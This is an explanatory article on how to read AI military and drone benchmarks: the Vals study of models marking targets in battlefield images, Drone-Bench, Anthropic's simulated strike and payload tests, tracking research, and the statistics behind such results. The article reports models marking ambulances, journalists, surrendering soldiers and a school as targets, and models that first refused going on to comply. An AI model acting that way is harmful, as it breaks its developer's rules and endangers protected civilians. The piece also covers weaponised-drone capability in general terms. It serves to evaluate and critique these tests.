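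Vals produced nearly 200 images resembling drone footage of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, ambulances and military vehicles. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, which cites TechCrunch, the researchers asked models to mark potential targets or report whether people were visible, rather than decide on strikes, which the models usually refused to do. A willingness score therefore depends on where the tester draws the line between helping with a decision and making it.

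The main measure was the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6% of its responses to ordinary requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71% and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79%. As IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* points out, these figures do not measure whether the selections were accurate. A response that marks a paramedic counts the same as one that marks a tank. Models that refused at first often complied later.

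Refusals also make mistakes difficult to compare. Suppose one model answers six requests out of 100 and marks the wrong thing every time, while another answers 71 and gets 60 right. The first looks safer because it made six mistakes and the second made 11. It is safer in the sense that it did less harm, but it is much worse at telling targets from civilians. A tester who wants to measure both harm and accuracy should report how often each model answered and how many of its answers were correct. Even that comparison can mislead if one model tends to refuse the difficult pictures and the other answers them all.

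Albeu reports that some models repeatedly marked ambulances, journalists in visible press vests and soldiers with their hands up. This evidence about accuracy suggests that the models are bad at the crucial task of distinguishing protected people and vehicles from legitimate targets, but it does not provide an error rate for real operations. Vals says that the study does not measure accuracy in combat conditions or on a working drone, for which current models are too slow. It sees a more immediate risk in someone using the models to label large amounts of combat video.

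The study also included satellite pictures of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a potential target in 22 of 32 trials (69%). IBTimes UK notes that the experiment did not show that Claude had any part in the strike.

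A single trial in which the model marked the school might have been a fluke, but Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 trials, so it made this error more often than not under these conditions. It was also inconsistent, as it left the school unmarked ten times. Repeating the trial cannot show how often Opus 5.5 would mark schools in general, because the sample contains only one school, however many trials Vals runs.

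The school is also not typical. It stands beside a military site and is of interest because of its recent history, so the error rate there may well be higher than elsewhere. The tester would learn more about schools in general from one trial at each of thirty-two different schools, especially if some stood next to military sites and others did not. The tester would also need to record how often the model marked ordinary houses, to help distinguish a model that confuses schools with barracks from one that marks almost every large building.

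Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that the uses in the study break their rules. Anthropic said it bans users who do this and was already developing further safeguards. It added that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it detects misuse, suspends accounts, and is working on more protection against misuse involving drones.

Anthropic also objected that the evaluation assesses Claude's image recognition rather than its competence or involvement in any real military operation. This is partly right, since the study did not test an operation and the school trials do depend on recognising a building. But the objection does not fit the main measure, because a model can mark a target in every picture without recognising anything correctly. For Anthropic, the 71% mostly shows how often Claude went along with a request that the company's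 own rules forbid.

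## Reading repeated runs and sub-task scores

In July, Claude Fable 5's best runs passed the Drone-Bench baseline on four sub-tasks, but its average passed on only three. Both figures summarise ten simulations. Readers can use mostly simple arithmetic to work out which success rates are compatible with results like these.

### The best of ten runs

Assume that a model has a fixed chance *p* of passing a sub-task in each run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not change the chances in another. The model fails a single run with probability 1 − p and fails ten in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. Every other outcome includes at least one pass, so:

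chance of at least one pass in ten runs = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If the chance p of passing a single run is 7%, the chance of ten failures is 0.93^10, or 0.48, so the model passes at least once in 52% of ten-run tests. If p is 20%, the chance of ten failures falls to 0.11, and the model passes at least once in 89% of tests.

A security guard who sends out the drone on ten working days needs it to work every time. If each flight succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of ten successes is p^10, which can be much lower than p.

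| Chance of passing one run | At least one pass in ten | Ten passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 7% | 52% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

"At least one pass in ten" therefore rules out very little, and even less when testers run many models and report the best result. If 15 models each made ten runs, with a 1% chance of passing each run, the chance of at least one pass would be 78%.

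A model's best score on Drone-Bench depends partly on how much its scores vary between runs. Suppose a model averages 85% of the baseline, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If its scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 100%. A steadier model that averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, would typically have a best run of 95%. The steadier model is better for most purposes, but only the erratic one would be likely to pass. With 100 runs instead of ten, the same erratic model's best score would typically be about 110%. Anyone who reports a best run should therefore give the number of runs.

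The best run can still be the right figure when a model writes code, because a user can ask for ten programs, test them all and keep the best one. Picking the best run would not help if the same program passed once and failed nine times, because nobody can know in advance which flight will succeed. Anthropic refers to "10 simulations" without specifying whether the model wrote a new program for each, so it is hard to tell which case applies to Drone-Bench.

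The user also needs a way to recognise the best program. Andon Labs can score a map because it knows where the walls are. An operator in an unfamiliar office might only learn which map is best by flying and crashing where the other maps are wrong. Even with a good scoring method, the winning program's score is probably partly luck, so the user should test it again on new runs and report only those results.

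### What a few successes or failures can support

Robocurve's robot arms stood the bottles upright in all ten attempts after the experimenters changed the controls. A system that works 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so this result doesn't establish perfect reliability.

The lowest plausible success rate, p, is the one at which ten successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p^10 = 0.025 gives p = 0.69, the lower end of the exact two-sided 95% *confidence interval*, which runs from 69% to 100%. A confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the results, and "95%" means the method produces a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

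A run of failures also leaves a range of plausible success rates. In Anthropic's simulated strike test, Claude Sonnet 5's software never reached a vehicle moving at road speed in 60 launches. If the launches were independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 5%, because a system with that rate would fail all 60 launches about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). This is a one-sided limit, which is suitable when the only question is how high the rate could be. The two-sided method used for the bottles gives 6%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the one-sided limit.

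Comparing two systems needs a separate calculation, because their intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be luck. With the original controls, the robot arms succeeded in five of ten attempts, which gives an interval of 19% to 81%. This overlaps with the 69% to 100% for the new controls, but all five failures in the 20 attempts happened with the original controls. If the controls made no difference, the five failures could be distributed over the 20 attempts in 15,504 equally likely ways, and only 252 of them would put all five with the original controls. The chance of that is 1.6%, or 3.3% after counting the equally lopsided result in the other direction. The new controls probably helped, though ten attempts with each cannot show precisely how much.

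### Sixty launches are not always sixty tests

These calculations can badly overstate the evidence when runs have something in common. The 32 trials with the picture of the school in Minab were an extreme example because they all used the same school.

The strike test is less extreme. Each model had five trials of twelve launches on each setting and could revise its code between launches. A model that found a good approach early in a trial would probably succeed in most of the remaining launches, but a model that started badly might never find one. Launches from the same trial therefore tend to have similar results. Statisticians call this *clustering*, and each trial is a cluster.

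On the easiest setting, with a parked and highly visible vehicle, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of launches, which is 48 out of 60. One common way to calculate an interval is the Wilson formula, where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of launches and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 60, the part before the ± is 0.832 and the part after it is 0.106. Dividing by 1.064 gives an interval of about 68% to 88%. This interval would be right if the 60 launches were independent.

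To allow for clustering, a tester needs the correlation within trials, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if launches from the same trial are no more alike than launches from different trials, and 1 if every launch in a trial has the same result. The *design effect* gives the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of launches:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of launches in each trial. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. Sixty launches provide about as much information as 9.2 independent ones (60 ÷ 6.5). Using 9.2 instead of 60 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 48% to 95%.

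The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, because estimating ρ requires the count for each trial and Anthropic gives only one success rate per setting. Forty-eight successes could mean nine or ten in every trial, or four perfect trials and one with no successes. In the second case, the evidence would be closer to four successes out of five. Even the wider interval is approximate, because five trials are very few for estimating how much trials vary.

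Some of the conclusions still hold after this correction. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 5% of launches on the same setting, and with ρ = 0.5 its interval would be about 1% to 36%, well below Opus 5's. Both models flew the same randomised scenarios, so neither had an easier set. Mythos Preview's 70% is much closer to Opus 5's 80%, and with this much clustering the difference would be weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

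The 80% strike rate also mixes early attempts with later ones, because the models were still revising their code. Code that missed twice at the start of a trial and then never missed again would score 83%, even though the finished version had worked every time. The strike rate helps measure how quickly a model finds a solution, but it is a poor estimate of how reliable that solution is. Anthropic's separate test of navigation with unreliable GPS comes closer to testing the finished program, because the models had twelve flights for development and were then scored on five unseen flights.

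The right way to handle clusters also depends on the claim. Laurente-Ticong reports on a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in which models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts across ten tasks. It got full marks on the piano, abacus, conveyor and warehouse navigation tasks, but never got any laundry into the washing machine. If each task had ten attempts, those four tasks would account for 40 of the 61 successes, and the other six for 21 successes in 60 attempts.

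Treating the 100 attempts as independent gives an interval of 51% to 70%. That is wider than necessary for a claim about repeating these ten tasks, because the piano task will probably go well again and the laundry task badly. It is far too narrow for a claim about household and industrial tasks in general, because the sample is then only ten tasks, with results ranging from complete success to complete failure.

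A *hierarchical bootstrap* can account for this structure. The computer resamples the original clusters, allowing repeats, then resamples the results within each cluster in the same way. It recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, applies the method to the length of task that Astra can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. Task length is the time a person would need. The estimate is 7.2 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 13 minutes and has no upper limit.

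This is probably partly because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and nearly perfect scores do not show where a model would start to fail. When the post added hypothetical benchmarks to the calculation, the interval in one scenario narrowed to between about 9 minutes and 1.2 hours, and the estimate fell to 25 minutes. Reporting only the 7.2-hour estimate would have hidden almost all of this uncertainty.

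A tester could use the same bootstrap on Drone-Bench, resampling the runs to estimate how much results vary between them. But because Drone-Bench has only one office, the bootstrap could not estimate how much results vary between offices, even with more runs.

### Combining five stages

World Journal reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above 90%. If a mission has five independent stages and each succeeds 90% of the time, all five will succeed 59% of the time (0.9^5). For the whole mission to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

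Stages on the same flight are rarely independent, though. Poor light in the office could make it harder both to locate the drone and to recognise the worker's face. If all the failures happened on the same flights, the mission would succeed 90% of the time. If each stage failed on a different 10% of flights, the mission would succeed only 50% of the time. So a 90% success rate at each stage is compatible with a mission success rate anywhere from 50% to 90%, as long as the stage rates come from complete missions.

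Benchmark rates for sub-tasks usually don't apply to a real mission, because the tester supplies good inputs for each sub-task, while in a mission each stage has to use whatever the earlier stages produced. The chance of mission success is the chance that the map is good enough, times the chance of locating the drone with that map, times the chance of navigating with those positions, and so on. If Localize works 90% of the time with the tester's map but only 40% of the time with the model's own, and the other four stages stay at 90%, the mission succeeds 26% of the time. This is below the 50% minimum that would hold if all five stages had worked 90% of the time in the mission. Anthropic reports this kind of compounding in Fable 5's real flight.

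The result can be better than the multiplication suggests because Navigate keeps calling Localize during the flight, so a good position estimate can correct an earlier bad one. But repeated calls also create more opportunities to fail. If a flight needed 20 correct estimates in a row and each was right 95% of the time, only 36% of flights would succeed. A figure like "95% on Localize" is hard to use unless the tester specifies whether it applies to each picture or to the whole flight.

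None of this arithmetic works on Drone-Bench's percentages, because they are not success rates. Multiplying Fable 5's 47% on Reconstruct by 100% for the other four sub-tasks gives 47%, but the drone could not get between rooms by itself. If a drone needs to locate a doorway to within 20 centimetres, a map that scores 47% of the baseline might never be good enough, while a somewhat better one might work almost every time.

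Partial credit causes the same problem in the humanoid benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, where GPT-6.2 Astra's mean score was 71.0 although it completed only 61 of 100 attempts. To turn a map score into a chance of success, Andon Labs would have to fly the mission with maps of varying quality and count how often it succeeded with each one. Even a score of 100% on every sub-task would only mean that the model matched the staff's software, and Anthropic does not say how often that software completes the mission.

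### Whether one sub-task hides a coming jump

Anthropic argues that Reconstruct was the missing capability in July and that the whole mission would suddenly become feasible once a model could do it. This could be right because the success rates of the stages multiply, so a very low rate at one stage keeps the overall rate low even if a model does well at the others.

Suppose two models each produce a usable map on 5% of flights, but the first succeeds 90% of the time on each of the other four stages and the second only 50%. If the stages are independent, the first completes 3.3% of missions and the second 0.3%. A tester who flew each model ten times would most likely see no completed missions from either. But if both models improved to making a usable map 90% of the time, the first would complete 59% of missions and the second less than 6%. Testing the stages separately reveals this difference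 in advance, so Anthropic has a good reason to do it.

The size of the jump from sub-task scores to mission capability depends on whether the five sub-tasks are *jointly sufficient*, meaning that any system that can do all five can do the mission. Anthropic says only that this is likely. The staff's successful flight supports it, but the staff also had to integrate the five algorithms, and no sub-task tests integration. For example, a position estimate that arrives half a second late might score perfectly on Localize and still cause a moving drone to hit a door frame.

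Matching the staff's scores also may not mean matching their capability, because two maps can have the same score but different mistakes. If the staff's map is slightly wrong everywhere and the model's is excellent except for one missing doorway, only the staff's drone can reach the worker behind that door.

Fable 5's real flight is a partial test of the missing-piece argument. The mapping errors explain the failure between rooms, as the argument predicts. But the argument is about models that have passed all five sub-tasks, and Fable 5 had passed four, so its flight could not show whether passing all five is enough.

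Bloj reports that Astra passed every sub-task, so Astra allows a fairer test of whether the sub-tasks are sufficient. If they are, Astra's software should complete the office mission about as often as the staff's software does. If it often gets lost or hits walls despite having good maps, something is missing from the benchmark.

Anthropic claims that separate sub-tasks have the advantage of making gradual progress visible where there would otherwise appear to be a jump. The two months between the July results and Astra's pass also show a limit to this advantage. The best Reconstruct score more than doubled in that time, so the sub-task itself improved abruptly. Someone reading the July scores could have correctly identified mapping as the bottleneck and expected the next advance there, but probably not so soon.

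### Whether the drone needs a map at all

Anthropic also describes all five sub-tasks as necessary, but they are necessary only for the plan that Andon Labs chose. A model that fails Reconstruct might still complete the mission another way, so a low score on that sub-task is not necessarily reassuring.

The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Дрон гони човек абсолютно сам и предвижда накъде ще бяга* (October 2026) that a drone from Purdue University follows a running person among trees and builds a 3D map as it flies, so nobody has to film the area beforehand. Reconstruct tests whether software can make a map from an earlier video, so software that fails it may still be able to follow someone using a map built during the flight.

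Drones can also travel quickly without a prepared map. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* describes MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology that completed two laps around 11 gates in 16.56 seconds without GPS or a preloaded map of the course. This is weaker evidence about the office, because the drone had learned to recognise racing gates, which are stationary and much more uniform than doorways.

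Neither example includes searching for someone in another room. *FlySearch* does involve searching, by direct control, and Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in about 40% of episodes. That early result came from simulated forests and cities and a model that is now old, but it shows that searching doesn't always require a separate mapping stage.

Andon Labs defended its design by saying that step-by-step control was too slow and that the models were bad at it. This is a good reason to have them write code, but a less convincing reason to require a map in advance. A model could also write a program that explores the office and builds its map during the flight, without having to wait for the model at every step.

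A program that finds the worker without following Andon Labs' plan might be harder to write than the five programs in Drone-Bench, because it would have to decide where to look next while avoiding obstacles it had never seen. No published result shows how well current models would do at writing one. A low Reconstruct score is therefore good evidence that a model cannot carry out Andon Labs' plan, but much weaker evidence that it cannot find the worker by another method.

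If the operator launches the drone when the worker is already in view, the map hardly matters, at least until she walks into another room. The drone first has to recognise her and keep up with her, and Fable 5's software did both better than the baseline on the real drone in July. A developer who was reassured by the 47% on Reconstruct would have overlooked this use.

### From the best run to the average run

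Anthropic estimates that models' average runs trail their best runs by about six months. Astra passed the benchmark in September 2026, which suggests that models' average runs will pass all five sub-tasks by about March 2027. That date is a reasonable first guess, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

The lag depends on how many runs the testers did, even when the models are equally good. For the model whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten runs is typically 15 points above the average. If average scores rise by 2.5 points a month, they take about six months to make up that difference. The best of three runs would be about 8 points above the average, for a lag of a little over three months, and the best of 100 would be 25 points above, for a lag of ten months.

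The estimate is also coarse because scores change only when a developer releases a new model. The fifteen models were released over about 26 months, roughly one every two months, and not all of them improved on the previous best. With so few releases, one long or short gap could have changed the estimate considerably. The rapid improvement in Reconstruct is another reason to doubt that the pace will stay the same.

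Astra may take less than the full six months. World Journal's report doesn't make clear what its scores above 90% represent, but if they are averages over repeated runs of each sub-task, Astra's typical run was already close to the baseline in September.

Reaching the baseline on average also falls short of what most people would call reliable. If a model's scores are spread evenly around the baseline, about half of its runs are below it. With five independent sub-tasks, it would then reach the baseline on all five only about 3% of the time. Many of the other runs might still produce a successful flight, because a program slightly worse than the staff's can still work. But even if the average reaches the baseline in March as forecast, the drone could still fail to find the worker on some days after that.

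The lag suggests that a performance seen once may become typical within a few model releases, so it makes more sense to rerun the benchmark whenever a stronger model appears than to wait six months. It also makes sense to publish every run so that others can see whether the average is catching up.

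## Judging whether a result holds in other conditions

Even if a model's software matched the baseline in every run of Drone-Bench, all those runs would still represent one office. A security guard in another building needs to know what the drone would do there, and can't learn that from more runs in the first office.

*External validity* is how far a result holds for places, people and conditions that nobody tested. A test can accurately measure how well a model follows a person in one office but predict little about how well it would do so in a railway station.

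A common problem of external validity is the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between performance in a simulator and with real hardware in a real place. A simulator contains only what its developers put into it. If they left out reflections, for example, a program could track a worker very well in the simulated office but follow the worker's reflection in a real glass door.

### How well simulated results carry over

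Much of the evidence on this gap comes from specialised trackers, which are AI systems that researchers train to follow a target. They differ from general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which write code, but a tracking program that one of those models writes has to handle the same blocked views and confusing backgrounds.

*Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 93% in simulation and 81.6% on a real drone, a drop of about 11 points. *CST-WM* (2026), which presents a rival tracker, reports that Sun and colleagues' tracker succeeded only 32.4% of the time in a different simulator. That run left out one of the tracker's components, which probably explains some of the drop. Even so, a simulated score may not carry over to another simulator, let alone to a real building, so readers can't predict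 a tracker's real-world success rate by subtracting 11 points from its simulated one.

*CST-WM* also compares its tracker with an earlier one, TrackVLA, in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. In simulation, the new tracker followed a single target successfully in 89% of runs and TrackVLA in 85%. On the real robot, the new tracker succeeded in 20 of 30 trials (67%) and TrackVLA in 14 of 30 (47%).

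The real trials were also harder, so the headline figures alone don't establish a large simulation-to-reality gap. Each real trial involved fast motion, *occlusion* (something blocking the view of the target) or a *distractor* (another person whom the tracker could mistake for the target). *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) reports that TrackVLA succeeded in 58% of simulated runs with distractors. It succeeded in six out of ten real trials with a distractor, so the gap almost disappears when both tests include one. Ten trials are too few to establish that there is no gap, since the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%, and the two tasks were not identical. But the distractors may have caused the drop in the headline figures.

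The type of robot matters too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTracker*, present a single tracker that is supposed to work on very different robots without retraining. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, compares it with an older method called Offline EVT:

- On a simulated road, AdaTracker succeeded 87% of the time and Offline EVT 79%, according to Wizwand's *Embodied Visual Tracking on UrbanRoad Unseen Virtual Environment*.
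- On a real four-legged robot, the rates were 100% and 60%, according to Wizwand's *Active Object Tracking on Quadruped Robot (real-world)*.
- On a real drone, they were 80% and 0%, according to Wizwand's *Active Object Tracking on Drone (real-world)*.

The two methods performed similarly on the simulated road but very differently on the drone, so the road results alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the drone results. However, AdaTracker had an advantage because Wu and colleagues designed it to adapt to new robots.

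These figures also need caution because Wizwand is a secondary source and does not give the number of trials. It spells out EL as "error localization", whereas *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* uses EL for episode length, which is how long a run lasts. All four rates on real robots are multiples of 20%, so each could come from as few as five trials. With five trials, Offline EVT's 0% on the drone would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, and the difference on the four-legged robot could easily be luck. A difference as large as the one on the drone would occur by chance only about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

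The method that did better in simulation also did better on the real robots, both here and in the *CST-WM* trials. This partly supports using simulators to rank systems, but it doesn't justify using a simulated success rate to predict the success rate in a real building.

### What changes outside the test

Changing most conditions from those in the test makes the task harder, because testers usually start with a setting in which the system has a reasonable chance of success. There are exceptions, so each condition is worth considering separately.

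| Condition | What may differ from the test | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Layout, glass, plain walls, outdoor space | Usually down, but up if the new place is simpler |
| Light | Dusk, glare, dark corridors | Down, though a better camera may offset it |
| Speed | A target that moves faster or turns suddenly | Down, but up if the tested drone was unusually slow and the new one is faster |
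| Crowding | More people, or people who look alike | Down, with more cases of following the wrong person |
| Occlusion | Longer periods behind partitions or other people | Down, and further the longer the target stays hidden |
| Communication delay | A slower link between the drone and the computer controlling it | Down, especially with fast targets; no effect if the software runs on the drone |
| Weather | Wind, rain, fog | Down outdoors; little effect indoors |
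| An unwilling person | Evasion or interference | Down, by an amount that tests with volunteers cannot show |

Changing the environment affects some systems much more than others. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* compares trackers in ten simulated environments. One of them, OpenTrackVLA, succeeded in 89% of runs in a simulated room but only 33% in a simulated suburb. The paper's own tracker succeeded in at least 89% of runs in all ten environments. Testing a system in a single office therefore cannot show whether it would perform as well elsewhere.

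Older evidence on the effect of light comes from recorded video. *ADTrack* (2021) introduced 70 sequences filmed by a drone at night. Several trackers lost their targets in typical scenes from this set, while ADTrack, which was built for darkness, kept tracking them. So poor light lowers scores, but better software can recover some of the loss. Recorded video probably understates the problem, because the camera's path is fixed. In a real flight, a drone that loses the worker may turn away from her, which makes it harder to find her again.

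Speed and delay are best considered together. In *The OODA Loop of Cloudlet-based Autonomous Drones* (Bala, Chanana and colleagues, 2024), a real drone followed a small wheeled robot that kept changing direction on an open sports field. The drone sent its video over a mobile network to a computer on the ground, which sent back commands. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how well the drone kept the robot in the centre of the picture, and any frame without the robot scored zero.

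The drone scored 0.78 when the robot moved at 1.5 metres a second, roughly walking pace. When Bala and colleagues added half a second of delay, the score fell only to 0.70. At 3.5 metres a second, the same delay reduced it from 0.67 to 0.44. Overall, the delay lowered the score much more when the robot moved faster, although the delayed drone did even worse at 2.5 metres a second than at 3.5.

The field results may not hold for the office mission, even though an office worker walks rather than runs, because the field had no partitions for the robot to disappear behind and no walls for the drone to hit. On a separate obstacle course, an extra quarter-second of delay roughly halved the drone's score. Bala and colleagues also warn that results could be quite different on a street full of cars, bicycles and pedestrians. More accurate recognition software made little difference on the field, but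 they suggest it might be decisive there.

A simulation can hide the effect of delay. With its default settings, the tracker in *CST-WM* takes 267 seconds to choose its next movement, but the simulated world stands still during that time. On the real robot, *CST-WM* used a reduced version that planned a movement every 1.4 seconds. Interpreting a simulated tracking score therefore requires knowing whether the target keeps moving while the software calculates.

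Occlusion causes trouble even with that advantage. In the simulated tests in *CST-WM*, TrackVLA found its target again after 71% of short occlusions and 48% of long ones, while the new tracker did so after 84% and 69%. A worker who passes behind a pillar in the office is therefore a much easier test than one who spends a minute behind a partition, so a report should specify how long the target was out of sight.

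Distractors can hurt some systems even more. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* lists an older tracker that succeeded in 76% of simulated runs with a single target but only 12% with distractors. In the same simulator, distractors lowered TrackVLA's success rate from 100% to 91%, but in another they lowered it by 27 points. Because tests with distractors can differ so much in difficulty, the tester should describe how many people there were and how similar they looked.

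A person who doesn't want to be followed differs from the other conditions because she can respond to what the drone does. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested countermeasures against person-tracking on three consumer drones. The countermeasures worked in 30% to 80% of attempts, depending on the drone and the intended effect. A test with volunteers who only walk around would not reveal this weakness. However, most people would not have such countermeasures ready, and an office worker who doesn't know about the drone might behave much like a volunteer.

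An otherwise good system may also be unable to track certain targets. Bala and colleagues flew a consumer drone with built-in sensors through their obstacle course, where it did far better than their own drone. But it could not attempt the tracking test, because its software recognised people and vehicles and the target was a robot the size of a small dog.

### How a crowd turns a small error rate into a large one

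Crowding also affects targeting, because the drone has to pick the right person before it can follow her. The effect can be large even if the software's accuracy on each face stays the same. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any test.

Suppose the drone's software wrongly matches a bystander to the photograph 0.1% of the time, and that errors on different bystanders are independent. With *n* bystanders:

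chance of at least one false match = 1 − 0.999^n

If software falsely matches one person in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match is 0.4% among four colleagues in an office and 99% among 5,000 people in a railway station, where it would produce five false matches on average. Keeping the chance at 1% in the station would require a false-match rate of about one in 500,000, so software that seemed almost perfect in the office might need to be 500 times better.

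A pilot with four colleagues would be very unlikely to reveal this. Even if the testers repeated the mission 100 times, they would have only 400 opportunities to see a false match, and a 67% chance of seeing none. If the same four people took part every time, the evidence would be weaker still, because those four might be easy for the software to distinguish.

The calculation depends on what "per bystander" means. A camera captures each person in many frames, and the software can make a mistake in each one. If the 0.1% applied to each frame, and the drone captured each of the four colleagues in 100 frames, the chance of at least one false match could be as high as 33%. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors on the same face would tend to cluster. As with Localize, the tester has to specify what the rate applies to.

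The result also depends on how the drone chooses whom to follow. If it follows the first person who looks similar enough, one false match can make the mission fail. A drone that looks at everybody before choosing the best match will follow a bystander only if that person resembles the photograph more than the worker does. This method works in a small room where she is definitely present. In the station, the drone could not see everyone at once, and the best match would always be the wrong person if she were not there.

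The operator could make the software stricter, but it would then miss the right person more often. The false-match rate alone doesn't show this trade-off, since software that never matches anyone has a rate of zero.

The same arithmetic applies when police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. If one wanted person and 5,000 others pass the camera, and the software recognises the wanted person 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, the police can expect 0.9 correct alerts and five false ones. About 85% of the alerts are therefore false, despite the low error rate for bystanders. Someone deciding whether to trust an alert needs the 85% figure, which rises as wanted people become rarer in the crowd.

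A false-alert rate from a police deployment would not apply directly to the office drone. The police compare each face with a whole watchlist, which creates more chances for a false match than comparing it with a single photograph. They can also place a fixed camera where people walk towards it, whereas a drone may see the worker from above or behind. An officer can look at an alert before anyone acts on it, but nobody checks the match if the drone starts following as soon as it finds one.

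### Anthropic's simulated drone tests

Anthropic's simulated drone tests of September 2026 show most clearly how much conditions matter for general-purpose models. In each test, Anthropic changed the conditions but kept the basic task the same.

In the strike test, Claude Opus 5, the best model, reached a parked vehicle in highly visible colours in 80% of launches. Its success rate fell to 47% when the vehicle moved at road speed, and to 30% when the vehicle changed speed and the roadside was cluttered. When the vehicle's colour blended into its surroundings, the rate was 8%, and no other model succeeded. No model consistently coped with camouflage, an evading vehicle or decoys.

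Each setting had only 60 launches, in five clusters, so the difference between 47% and 30% could be partly luck. The fall from 80% to 8% is much too large to be luck.

In a second test, the drone had to release a payload over a target, and a flight counted as a success if the median drop landed within five metres. The table compares three of the five models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
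|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Strike: vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Strike: low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Payload: stationary, marked target | Almost 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Payload: target moving at about 3 metres a second | 76% | 77% | 53% |
| Payload: camouflaged car zigzagging among obstacles | 44% | 53% | Almost 0% |
| Payload: weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | Almost 0% |

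The payload results show that conditions can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 5 against the camouflaged car, but much worse in gusting wind. Claude Sonnet 5, which is not in the table, beat Kimi K3 on the stationary target with 92%. But it missed the moving target on most attempts, while K3 succeeded on 53%. A claim that one model is better than another therefore also needs to state the conditions.

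Performance dropped particularly sharply in a third test, of navigation with unreliable GPS. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights, while K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when the signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. A tester who had used only clean GPS would have concluded that K3 and Opus 5 navigated about equally well.

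Averages hide these differences. Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of launches across all nine strike settings, but that figure depends on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include. Averaging only the four settings with rates of 80%, 47%, 30% and 8% gives 41%. Neither average predicts performance in a particular place unless conditions there occur in the same proportions as in the test.

Anthropic also randomised every launch, for example by varying the vehicle's distance and its position on the road. This made it harder for a model to succeed by memorising one scenario. But the conditions varied only within each setting. A high score on the parked vehicle therefore showed only that the software could handle similar parked vehicles, and the score fell when the setting changed.

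### Whether the results are a floor

Anthropic argues that its results are better read as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, with a fixed number of flights and without internet access, a library of complete solutions or a human partner to study the flight data. Anthropic thinks a partner who could do research and real-world tests would help correct most of the mistakes that limited the weaker models.

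The equipment was also worse than what some real drones carry. Drones in use have had multiple cameras, sharper cameras or infrared cameras, and some have a separate component that tracks the target. Anthropic says such a component would remove the failure that dominated the harder settings. The 8% result at low contrast is therefore weak evidence of how a drone with that component would perform, although much of any improvement would be due to the component.

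Other features of the tests made them easier than reality. The simulated pictures were far simpler than real ones, so the software that interpreted them didn't have to be as robust. The strike test began with the drone in the air, the vehicle in view and its position marked in the first picture. The models also had rough information about how the vehicle would move. The tests used no hardware, so failures such as an overheated motor or a loose camera could not occur.

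The simple rendering did not always help the models. Anthropic notes that a vehicle is easier to camouflage in the simulator than in real life. Success rates in the simulator may therefore be too high in the easy settings and too low in the hard ones, and these errors do not cancel out for someone interested in one particular condition.

Whether the results are a floor depends on the conditions being considered. Anthropic is almost certainly right that they are a floor for how well these models could do in the same simulator with more help. A person using the model with internet access and more attempts could hardly do worse than the model alone, since they could always keep the program the model wrote on its own.

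The argument is much weaker for real flights. Help from a partner would raise the success rate and real hardware might lower it, but Anthropic measured neither effect. In a hypothetical case, Opus 5's 80% could fall to 40% on a real drone, and a partner might then raise it to 60%, still below the supposed floor. The simulated results don't rule this out. Where the models scored close to zero, the floor is almost certainly correct but not very informative.

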